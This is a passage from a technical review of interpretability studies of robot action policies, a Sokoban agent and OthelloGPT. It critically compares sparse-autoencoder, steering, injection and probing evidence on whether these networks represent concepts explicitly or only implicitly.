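| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
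| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

A memorised feature can still have a clear meaning. Swann and colleagues randomly sampled 20 features from each of six dictionaries and could interpret 95 of the 120.

The classifier undercounts general features, however, because it depends heavily on the onset count. If a feature fired once in every LIBERO episode, for a tenth of the episode and with negligible strength, its probability of being general would be σ(−4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 − 0.04), or about 0.37. The classifier would call it memorised even though no feature could have higher coverage. In a real example from Swann and colleagues, the classifier counts feature 1939 as memorised, although it fires once at the start of 73 per cent of episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the arm's home position.

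Another paper, *Beyond Task Success*, nonetheless uses these measures, along with three others, to classify features in VLAs and in policies that also internally predict future images.

Swann and colleagues attribute the larger share of general features on DROID to its size and diversity. That is plausible, but the two classifiers score features differently. With the DROID coefficients, the hypothetical feature above would have a probability of being general of about 0.77 instead of 0.37, so part of the gap between 2.6 and 10.8 per cent could come from the scoring. A fairer comparison uses the DROID classifier throughout. As training on DROID continued from 10,000 to 90,000 steps, the median probability of being general fell slightly, from 0.190 to 0.181. It was 0.206 in a model trained with knowledge insulation, a method that protects the backbone's pretrained representations while the action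 expert learns. Swann and colleagues call these differences subtle, and the differences are only weak evidence about how training affects generality.

Swann and colleagues got their most interesting results by steering with the general features. Feature 128 normally fires when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. In all three tasks they tried, adding its direction to the activations made the robot approach the target object and hover there without picking it up. Feature 1902 fires while the robot carries an object, and more strongly as it nears the goal. Steering with it made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the goal, and in one run the arm pushed the basket out of the way.

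Both results fit the features' labels. But Swann and colleagues do not describe moving the goal in these runs, so feature 1902 could stand for "near the basket" or for "near that spot on the table". They also report that steering with many features that had clear meanings produced little effect or an unpredictable one.

### Names that hold on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion that most features are memorised, arguing that it depends on how Swann and colleagues built and labelled their dictionaries. Swann and colleagues averaged across tokens, which mixes the few tokens that carry the coming action with hundreds of image patches. A person then named each feature by looking at the episodes where it fired, and Ahmed and colleagues object that nobody tested the names on other episodes. That objection is slightly unfair, because Swann and colleagues did check their hand-labelled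 general features on further episodes, although only by eye.

Ahmed and colleagues instead encoded every token separately and named features by the precision and recall rule described earlier, with a minimum recall of only 5 per cent. To keep its name on held-out episodes, a feature must also fire at least 50 times there, in at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings in any one episode. For OpenVLA, the held-out episodes came from eight new starting states and from a tenth task that they had not used to train the autoencoder or choose names.

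In each of three LIBERO suites, 15 to 31 features for decisions, such as "gripper closing next", and 13 to 28 features for states, such as "bowl grasped", kept their names at the new starting states. The same rule produced no names when applied to OpenVLA's neurons, its raw activation coordinates, random directions, shuffled labels or a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy. OpenVLA's named features therefore don't come from chance or from the images alone.

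The advantage was smaller in policies with an action expert. The table shows how many concepts could be identified from at least one feature, coordinate or direction on held-out episodes. LingBot-VLA is a policy for a two-armed robot. The ranges cover different training runs, signs or tasks.

| Policy and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
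| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |

Many directions in an action expert correlate with the movement it is about to output, so even a random direction can match a motion concept. The autoencoder helped most in finding concepts about the state of the robot and its surroundings. On a physical robot running π0.5, autoencoder features from the backbone matched 14 concepts in one task and six in another at the last token of the instruction, while raw coordinates and random directions matched none. A linear probe could read every concept from both the backbone and the action expert, so the activations contained information even about concepts that no feature matched.

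These results show that VLAs have some general features, which is consistent with Swann and colleagues, who classed 0.4 per cent of features as general. The proportion is similar in OpenVLA, where at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, or about 0.4 per cent, kept their names at new starting states. An unnamed feature isn't necessarily memorised, since it may represent something that was not on the list of concepts. But the naming result gives no reason to think that most of OpenVLA's features are general.

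A named feature can also be fairly specific. Suppose a feature fires only when the gripper closes on a black bowl in one corner of the table, and these closures make up 8 per cent of the total. It still qualifies as "gripper closing next", with perfect precision and a recall of 0.08. Swann and colleagues' classifier would probably classify it as memorised, because it fires in few episodes. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' rule assigned 4,425 features to only 31 concepts, an average of about 143 each, so many of these features may well cover only part of their concept.

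The unseen task is also a weaker test than it seems. It was new to the autoencoder, but the policy had presumably been trained on it, because the released OpenVLA checkpoints were fine-tuned on whole LIBERO suites. The tasks in a suite also tend to share a scene. If a feature's name still fits on the unseen task, it generalises beyond the episodes used to choose it, but not necessarily to situations outside the policy's own training.

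### Clamping motion features

For decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the policy acts on the feature. On the held-out task, they clamped individual OpenVLA features to 1.5 times their highest recorded values, one per trial, and measured the share of steps at which the action went in the direction named by the feature's label. They tested 14 motion concepts, such as "move up" and "turn".

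Twelve of the features raised the share of matching steps from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Eleven of the twelve were for straight-line movements, and with these the arm ended 5 to 22 centimetres from its usual position after twenty steps. Other features clamped to the same multiple, and random directions of equal length, never raised the share by more than 8 points. The remaining two of the fourteen, both for moving down, raised it less, from 34 to 68 per cent and from 35 to 54 per cent.

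OpenVLA therefore has individual features that drive particular movements. A policy that replays stored movements would also need internal states for "move up" and "move left", so these results don't show that OpenVLA uses concepts such as "the bowl is in the gripper". Ahmed and colleagues named features for several such concepts but clamped only the features for decisions.

On π0.5, clamping features had the opposite of the expected effect. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, while clamping random features raised it to 48 per cent. Clamping features that fired mostly during movement along −x, but too imprecisely to be named, pushed the arm along +x. One of them raised the share of +x steps to 100 per cent and reduced task success from 100 per cent to zero.

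Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, the direction in activation space that most increases movement along a given axis. All nine named features they tested pointed slightly against the gradient for their own label. Four probes trained with labels did too, which shows that the autoencoder isn't the cause of the mismatch.

Flow matching suggests a possible reason. At each step of refinement, the action expert receives a partly finished action and outputs a correction. If **x** is the current action, **a** is the action it is heading for and *t* runs from 0 to 1 over the refinement, the correction is

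**v** = (**a** − **x**) / (1 − *t*)

Near the last step, **x** is almost the same as **a**, so a feature that represents **x** predicts the final movement very well. But **x** has a minus sign in the formula, so raising the feature would make the action seem already too far along +x, and the network would move it in the opposite direction. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59 per cent of the variance in the expert's activations at the last step reflected the action it was generating. Clamping the feature only at the first step, where **x** is still noise, would test this explanation.

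Ahmed and colleagues maintain that the feature's name still identifies the quantity the policy acts through. By the criterion used here, however, a feature that means "moving along +x" should make the arm move that way. If it has the opposite effect, it may carry accurate information about the coming movement, but later layers don't use it as a command to make it.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* ranks features by whether their activation changes when the arm's path does, such as at the start of a lift. On OpenVLA, editing single features chosen this way measurably reduced success. In π0.5, the backbone barely responded to single-feature edits, but removing features from the action expert caused failure under nearly every ranking that favoured active ones. If removing almost any active feature causes failure, the failure is poor evidence that any one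 of them is labelled correctly.

Grant and colleagues also found that policies differed widely in how often removing one feature had no effect, from 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried.

A more promising test uses mistakes in Ahmed and colleagues' failure reports. They built a monitor that raises an alarm when named features depart from their usual pattern, and it caught 99 per cent of failures on π0.5 in simulation. A language model then described each failure from the record of named features. On the physical robot, it often reported a failure to place a lid that the robot had never grasped, because features for holding the lid had fired briefly. The brief firing could be noise, or the policy could have misrepresented the lid as being in the robot's hand. If the arm moved toward the pot whenever these features fired by mistake, the policy would be acting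 on its own state instead of the actual situation, as an explicitly held concept requires.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* compares successful runs with failed ones. That comparison alone can't show whether a feature represents a task concept or a familiar place. A feature that predicts failure could represent a slipped grasp or respond to an unusual layout.

### Replaying one task in another scene

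Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't reveal whether a policy represents an object or the object's location, because the two always occurred together in its training data. They therefore replaced much more of the computation, recording a policy's activations during task A and inserting them while the policy was processing scene B and the instruction for task B. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of task A would adapt it to scene B, while one that replays coordinates would repeat the movements from task A.

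One experiment on π0.5 inserted activations from task A while the robot was attempting task B. These replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every time step. The robot's actions were closer in direction to those of task A than to those of task B in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6 per cent. Random activations of the same size also disrupted the robot, but its actions then resembled those of task A no more often than expected by chance.

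The other policies followed A less consistently. The main figures leave out steps at which the action was about equally close to A and B, which matters a great deal for some models:

| Policy | Follows A, near-ties excluded | Follows A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

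For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure, the velocity of the robot's hand. Grant and colleagues suggest that injection affects SmolVLA less because its action layers alternate between processing the action and drawing on the backbone. But SmolVLA's lower figure could also reflect a weaker intervention. They overwrote a layer's whole output in the other models, whereas in SmolVLA they replaced only what one component added to that output.

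The standard for "following A" is also loose. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of A's recorded steps before injecting them into three retrained versions of π0.5, 70 to 83 per cent of episodes still counted as following A.

The experiment was repeated with a physical arm. Injecting the activations for stacking blocks made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to stack blocks, injecting the activations for the toy task made the arm reach for the toy in all 26 runs and put it in the bowl in 18. Without injection, the arm never did the task it had not been instructed to do.

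Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. They conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the injection replaces nearly everything that determines the action. After the last layer, the action expert has only to convert its activations into a movement, and scene B has no other way to affect the result. Grant and colleagues give the outcome themselves. If **a** is the action recorded in A, and **n**(A) and **n**(B) are the random noise at the start of each run, the injected policy outputs

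**a** + **n**(B) − **n**(A)

When they also reused A's noise in simulation, the output matched A's action exactly.

Any policy of this design would give the same result, whatever its earlier layers represent. A policy might recognise the soup in layer 3, locate it in layer 8 and plan a path to it in layer 12. Overwriting layer 17 with a recording would discard all of this, and the arm would repeat the recorded path. The same applies to the 50 runs with a moved object, because the recording contains nothing about where the object went. When Grant and colleagues gave the same arm the right instruction without injection, it reached the moved object.

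The injection doesn't establish that the movements are tied to absolute positions either. In LIBERO, π0.5's actions are small displacements from the arm's current position. Replaying the same displacements from the same starting position will bring the arm to the same place, even if the network never represents that place. Starting the arm ten centimetres to one side would help to distinguish replayed displacements from a movement aimed at fixed coordinates. The displacements should end ten centimetres from the recorded place, while the aimed movement should still reach it.

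Another experiment by Grant and colleagues shows that earlier layers do hold some information about the task. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the true instruction. They then added a single direction to layer 2 of the backbone, calculated from the difference between the true instruction and the filler, and the robot completed the task in 113 runs. It completed the task in six runs with a random direction and two with the direction for another task.

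A direction built from just 32 sparse features also worked, succeeding in 64 of 150 runs at layer 5, compared with 74 for the original direction. This is better evidence for a task concept than a motion feature provides, because the edit selects a whole task and the rest of the network computes the movements.

It is still unclear what that state represents. Grant and colleagues calculated the direction in the same scene where they used it, so it could mean "the soup is the target" or "run the movement stored for this instruction". Their tests with altered instructions favour the second reading. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Replacing the object's name with another did not clearly change where the arm ended up. The policy may therefore use the instruction mainly as a cue to start, and select the movement based on the scene.

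### What averaging removes

The robot policy π0.5 almost always failed when it ran on Grant and colleagues' averaged reconstructions, although they explained most of the variance. It received the same average at all 50 action tokens. This failure is directly relevant to the dispute between Swann and Ahmed.

Averaging activations across tokens before encoding them can erase differences between the tokens, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the average perfectly. For example, if one token has an activation of +1 for moving towards an object and another has −1 for moving away, their average is zero. The policy then receives zero at both tokens, and the distinction is lost. When Grant and colleagues encoded each token separately, π0.5 kept a success rate of 81.3 per cent.

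Other policies tolerated averaging:

| Policy | Unedited | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

These figures apply when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Keeping the original activation and adding only the edit avoided most of the damage in small tests on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. Swann and colleagues steered this way, so these figures don't undermine their steering experiments.

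A reconstruction test casts doubt on the proportions Swann and colleagues report. In one LIBERO suite, replacing the activations of π0.5's backbone with averaged reconstructions reduced success to zero at every layer from 0 to 12, while replacing them at layers 14 to 17 retained 60 to 85 per cent. They concentrated on layers 5 and 11, so their dictionaries came from averages that lacked information the policy needs at those layers. Some general features may have been lost with that information.

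They also tried averaging less, keeping one vector for each camera and one for each word of the instruction. The resulting dictionaries were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten features per layer appeared general. Ahmed and colleagues found many more general features in π0.5, but they kept every image patch separate, used dictionaries four times as wide as the layer and judged features by a different rule. Any of these choices could explain the difference.

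Encoding tokens separately doesn't guarantee that a policy will still work when its activations are replaced with reconstructions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* also encodes tokens separately, and at layer 16 of OpenVLA its reconstructions explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but success fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA has to pick one of 256 values for each part of an action, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors build up as the robot moves. In π0.5, whose actions are continuous, success stayed above 95 per cent at every layer tested. If an autoencoder's reconstructions stop the policy from working, failing to find a concept among its features is weak evidence that the policy lacks that concept.

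### Where the findings conflict

Many of the claims that seem to conflict are compatible. Most features can be specific to certain scenes while a few hundred are general, and a policy can represent a goal in its early layers while its last layers contain only commands for the arm.

Evidence conflicts on whether π0.5 depends on objects being in their usual places. To produce failures for their monitor, Ahmed and colleagues moved every object by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and rotated it by up to 45 degrees. The policy still succeeded in 280 of the first 400 attempts. If the displacements were spread evenly over a circle of 12-centimetre radius, fewer than 3 per cent of objects would land within two centimetres of their original place, so a policy that replayed fixed movements would almost always miss.

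Grant and colleagues cite tests with success rates of 8 to 38 per cent. Those tests covered whole suites and moved objects in different ways from the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, who chose one task per suite on which π0.5 was very accurate. Running the same displacements on the same tasks would show how far the policy can adjust. It may well correct for moderate shifts around a familiar position and fail on larger ones.

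Ahmed and colleagues also found features in π0.5 that track an object's position in the image. One detected the basket in image patches with a precision of 0.92 on unseen layouts, whereas patch position alone would have given 0.09. So the network distinguishes the basket from its usual location, at least in the part that processes images. The pretrained model could probably do this before it controlled a robot, and nobody has yet shown that the arm's movements depend on these features.

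### Moving the target

Grant and colleagues are right that an object and its usual place are hard to separate, but the difficulty comes from the scenes, and editing more of the network doesn't remove it. Steering with a single feature could separate them if the object had been moved. For example, if an experimenter moves the basket, steers with feature 1902, and the arm goes to the basket's new place, then the feature doesn't stand for a fixed spot.

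The goal direction in π0.5's backbone would allow a more complete test. The experimenter would calculate it with the soup on the left, then move the soup to the right and put a different object in its old place. The robot would get the filler text instead of an instruction, and its arm would start ten centimetres from the usual position. With the direction added at layer 2, the possible explanations predict different destinations:

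| What the added direction selects | Where the arm should go |
|---|---|
| The soup, as an object | The soup's new place |
| The soup's usual place | The old place, and the object now there |
| A fixed series of displacements | Ten centimetres from the old place |

The test makes sense only if the policy can reach the soup in its new place when given the true instruction, so the experimenter should check that first. Injecting the last two layers would be a useful comparison because it should replay the recorded movements even in a policy that passes.

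If the arm goes to the soup, the experimenter can repeat the test with sparse features instead of the full direction. Features that make the arm choose the soup in many layouts, including ones the policy wasn't trained on, would meet the requirement that a concept keep its state across situations. The experimenter could also edit the policy's representation of the soup's position while the soup stays in view. If the policy holds the position explicitly, the arm should reach for the wrong place from any starting point until new camera images correct the mistake.

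A simpler comparison would resolve most of the dispute about memorisation. Researchers could train two autoencoders on the same π0.5 recordings, one on averaged activations and the other on separate tokens, then apply both scoring rules to the features each one learns. If separate tokens produced many more general features under either rule, Ahmed and colleagues would be right that averaging hid them. If the count depended mainly on the rule, the two groups would largely be using different definitions of a general feature.

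## If no feature is found, is the computation implicit?

When Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on their Sokoban agent, none of the features they reported showed where a box would go later in the level. However, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found these routes represented in single channels of the same network, readable without an autoencoder. The maps in these channels are shifted by up to two squares from the level itself, so a person inspecting features by eye could easily overlook one that matches a route.

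A failed search is stronger evidence that a concept is absent when such searches more reliably find concepts that are present. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered between 7 and 43 per cent of the known features, depending on their design. Suppose a researcher initially gives a policy a 50 per cent chance of having a concept, and the search never produces a false match. If the recovery rate is 43 per cent, finding nothing lowers that probability to 36 per cent. If the rate is 8 per cent, finding nothing lowers it only to 48 per cent.

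### How a search can miss a concept

The dictionary may be too small, since larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack. The type of autoencoder also matters. In the easiest setting that Korznikov and colleagues tried, all 3,200 true features were equally common and the autoencoders' settings matched the data. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK recovered three in total, even though it explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

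The autoencoder may also be trained on the wrong layer, or on one that holds only part of the concept. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second Sokoban network with no memory between steps. A probe for future box moves reached an F1 of at most 63.9 per cent on any single layer, but 84.5 per cent on all the layers together. An autoencoder trained on one layer would have had access to only part of the plan.

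A concept can be spread over several features even when an autoencoder reconstructs its input very well. For *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered the full set of true features. The learned direction closest to a true feature typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and the codes had roughly ten times as many active features as they should have. At a cosine of 0.6, only 36 per cent of a direction's squared length lies along the true feature. A researcher scoring these features one at a time might find no good match for a concept, though the code contained all the information. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned settings, so autoencoders may do better in the others.

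Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that some networks distinguish items by the size of an activation as well as its direction. Suppose a robot policy encodes how far its gripper is open as a strength between 0 and 1 along one direction, and the concept is "half open". A ReLU feature that reads this direction can exclude the closed gripper or the fully open one, but not both. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that allows curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the standard designs missed.

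The autoencoder may also leave the concept out of its reconstruction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each equal to +0.5 or −0.5 and each standing for a different concept. An autoencoder that can keep only one coordinate has a squared error of 0.25 whichever it drops, but the choice determines which concept is lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that reconstructions with the same error and sparsity can preserve different linear readouts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses under superposition. In its model, the more a feature overlaps with others, the more the autoencoder shrinks it, and some features vanish. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that what autoencoders leave out still has predictable structure. Training a probe on the error, **h** − **ĥ**, is a simple way to check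 whether a missing concept is there.

### The scale of the data

An autoencoder can also miss features because of how its input is scaled. A network's last layer converts activations into logits and amplifies some directions more than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, compared autoencoders trained on logits with autoencoders trained on the same information with the amplification undone. If the last layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first counts 10,000 times as much in the loss on logits as an equal error along the second. Training on logits then does little to make the autoencoder represent the weaker direction accurately.

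They tested this on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, where the strongest amplification was 100 times the weakest. When the features came from the space before amplification, the learned directions had an average cosine with the true ones of 0.506 for the autoencoder trained on logits and 0.913 for the one trained without the amplification. In a separate experiment with features generated in the amplified space, the autoencoder trained on logits did better, at 0.836 compared with 0.482.

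Two autoencoders can receive exactly the same information and still recover different features, which is another reason for caution when no feature is found. Undoing the amplification isn't always better. Xiao and Wilson could predict the better choice from the geometry of the data in all 36 trials, but only within one family of artificial data. The true features of real networks are unknown, so there they measured other things, such as reconstruction, which improved in five of the six game-playing policies they evaluated.

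Most of the agent studies described so far trained autoencoders on internal activations, not logits, so they largely avoid this problem. In language models, Xiao and Wilson found that ordinary autoencoders trained on activations did almost as well as the corrected ones. The problem is more relevant to the hidden-rule agent, because Tan and colleagues added a loss term that rewards codes for predicting the agent's logits. If the agent has a state for the rule that only weakly affects the logits, that term would do little to preserve it.

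### Walking in circles

A labelled probe avoids many of these problems, so its failures are also more informative. For example, the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this gives the agent more time to plan, because its network refines the plan a little at every step.

Their evidence for this is good. They compared the steps at which cycles began with steps at the same point in other episodes. The plan a probe could read from the network was worse at the start of a cycle, with an F1 of 51.1 per cent compared with 68.1. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. They also gave the agent time without letting it move, by showing it the same image repeatedly and ignoring its actions. Six of these steps at the start of a level removed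 about three-quarters of the early cycles. When they replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

The description "It is stalling until it has a plan" therefore predicts the agent's behaviour well, much as the remark about getting the queen out early did for Dennett's chess program. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained a linear probe on activations from the whole board to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe had an F1 of 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always guessing "yes". They take this to suggest that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

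The result does show that this information is not as easy to read from the activations as the plan is. But the probe was better than guessing. Always answering "yes" would score 12.8 per cent, which implies that the agent was in a cycle at about 7 per cent of the steps. If the probe's precision and recall were equal, 31 per cent of the steps it flagged were in a cycle, more than four times the rate expected by chance.

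The data were also poorly suited to the question. They excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles begin in those steps. The agent also walks in circles later in some episodes, once the level has become unsolvable. If the data included those cycles, a single probe direction had to fit two different behaviours.

The probe may have used the wrong label. Whether a step belongs to a cycle depends on whether the agent later returns to the same square, which may not be settled when the cycle begins. An agent that stalls on purpose would have more use for a state such as "the plan isn't ready", which the probe didn't test for. The cycles are therefore a good candidate for an implicit pattern, but the network may still represent the need to wait.

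### The plan is in the activations

By contrast, the agent's plan is explicit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's three layers carry parts of the plan, 20 of them for box moves. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

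To test whether the agent uses these channels to store its plan between steps, the researchers erased the values carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current image. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. For an equal comparison, they also erased 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which cut it by 41.3 per cent.

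They then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. The table shows how often they succeeded over 10,000 steps, with the probes from the 2024 study for comparison:

| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-move channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-move channels | 53.2% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Direction found by the box-move probe | 82.5% |
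| Direction found by the agent-move probe | 20.7% |

An edit counts as a success here if it can produce at least one of the alternative moves. The lower 49.3 per cent given earlier for the box-move probe is an average over attempts, some of which would have trapped a box. The agent-move channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The large gap between those channels and the corresponding probe is a reason for caution about probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

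### The rule is in the weights

Because the plan is so easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could also work out how the network builds it. Consider a box in column 2 of a straight corridor with a target in column 8. The box needs a push to the right from each of columns 2 to 7. Let *p*(*c*) be the activity of the "box right" channel at column *c*. In simplified form, the network updates it as follows:

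*p*′(*c*) = *g*(*u* *p*(*c*) + *v* *p*(*c* − 1) + *w* *p*(*c* + 1) + *e*(*c*))

Here *g* keeps the result within bounds, and *e*(*c*) depends on what the image shows near column *c*. The numbers *u*, *v* and *w* are weights. A positive *v* extends the plan forwards: if the plan includes a push to the right from column 2, the box will arrive in column 3, so column 3 becomes active too. A positive *w* extends the plan backwards from the target in the same way. The image first activates the two ends of the route, and two updates join them:

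| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | – | – | – | – | On |
| After one update | On | On | – | – | On | On |
| After two updates | On | On | On | On | On | On |

At the target and behind the box, *e*(*c*) is negative, which stops the plan from extending further. Weaker weights connect the channels for different directions, so a run of "down" can continue as a run of "right". Because these weights are weaker, the plan usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead.

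Walls produce negative activations, and if a route runs into a wall, the same weights carry these activations back along the route and erase it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these activations positive, the neighbouring part of the plan stopped fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones.

If two routes lead away from a box, the channels for their directions suppress each other at the box's square until only the stronger one is active. Setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active.

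The pattern is clear in the average over many channels, but most individual sets of weights depart from it, often by a shift of a square or two. Four other networks trained from different random starts had similar averages. The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

Still, it was good enough to repair a failure. The original network could solve a family of zigzag levels only up to a size of 15 by 15, because plan activity faded along the longer routes. Multiplying the weights that update the plan by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. (The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for a different, 40-by-40 level, but the appendix reports that 1.2 solved that level and that 1.4 made the plan unstable.)

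A search of the agent's activations for concepts would find the plan but not the rule that extends it. The weights *v* and *w* encode this rule, which is that a push moves a box by one square. The weights are the same at every step of every level, so no activation varies with whether the rule holds, and an autoencoder trained on activations has no variation from which to learn a feature for it. In Dennett's terms, the network represents the rule tacitly, as a pocket calculator represents arithmetic.

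A policy's weights can hold whatever stays the same throughout training, so its activations need to represent only what varies between situations. If some Sokoban levels had slippery floors on which boxes slid two squares, the agent would have to represent the floor type, and that would probably show up as a feature. The hidden-rule game is a real example, since its rule differs between episodes.

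### Legal moves in Othello

OthelloGPT, the language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in Othello, shows a similar division. Players take turns placing black and white pieces. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour.

The search for a linear representation of the board in OthelloGPT failed at first. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that Li and colleagues first used linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, but the probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra non-linear layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, so the representation seemed to be non-linear.

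Later in 2023, researchers labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. A piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. Colour therefore depends on whether two facts agree, which no weighted sum of the two can express. The information had been linear all along, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Editing the new directions also changed the model's moves, so the model uses them.

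The rules look different. Work from 2024 found neurons that apply to only a few squares. For example, one activates when a player has just moved at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. To find such neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing such neurons with their trees preserved most of the model's accuracy, while removing them reduced it sharply.

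They also tested individual patterns by removing, for each square, the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the model's probability for the square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of cases where that pattern applied, compared with 7.9 per cent where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, but the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the cases where their pattern applied, so other mechanisms must contribute.

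A person can state the rule for legal moves in Othello in one sentence that covers every square and direction, but OthelloGPT appears to rely largely on many local versions of it. An autoencoder might well find a feature for "this diagonal makes H3 legal", because that varies from position to position, but not one for the general rule. The Sokoban network can use a single set of weights partly because its convolutional design applies the same weights at every square. OthelloGPT has no built-in sharing across squares and may have had to learn the rule piece by piece.

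This description doesn't cover everything the model does. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short tree. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work on circuits that track how ownership changes from move to move without following such local rules.

### Evidence for implicit computation

The best evidence that a computation is implicit is an account of how the behaviour arises without a state for the concept. The clearest case is the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan activity doesn't reflect the length of a route, even though training penalised every step. The network extends all routes at about the same speed, so a shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the others.

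This account predicts a mistake that an agent comparing lengths would not make. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of seven, and edited the network's starting state so that each route was missing only two squares. The agent took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and still two from the shorter, it took the shorter. They tried this on only one level, but it is much stronger evidence than a failed search for a feature, because they reversed the agent's choice just by leaving one more square of the longer route to be filled in.

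A probe could have given the impression that the agent's preference between routes is explicit. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance in the network's own estimate of future reward from its activations. That estimate depends mainly on how many steps remain, and they think the probe was in effect counting the squares on the planned path. The length of the plan is therefore easy to read from the activations, even though the agent doesn't seem to use it to choose between routes. So the same agent can represent explicitly where its boxes will go while its preference between routes is implicit.

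Nobody has yet explained the agent's cycles in this way, but the plan channels allow a test. At the start of a level where the agent normally walks in a cycle, an experimenter could write a complete and correct plan into the channels. If the agent then sets off at once, the condition of the plan controls the waiting, and the network needs no separate state for "stalling". If it still walks the cycle, something else must cause it, and training a probe on the first five steps would be a sensible way to look for that cause.
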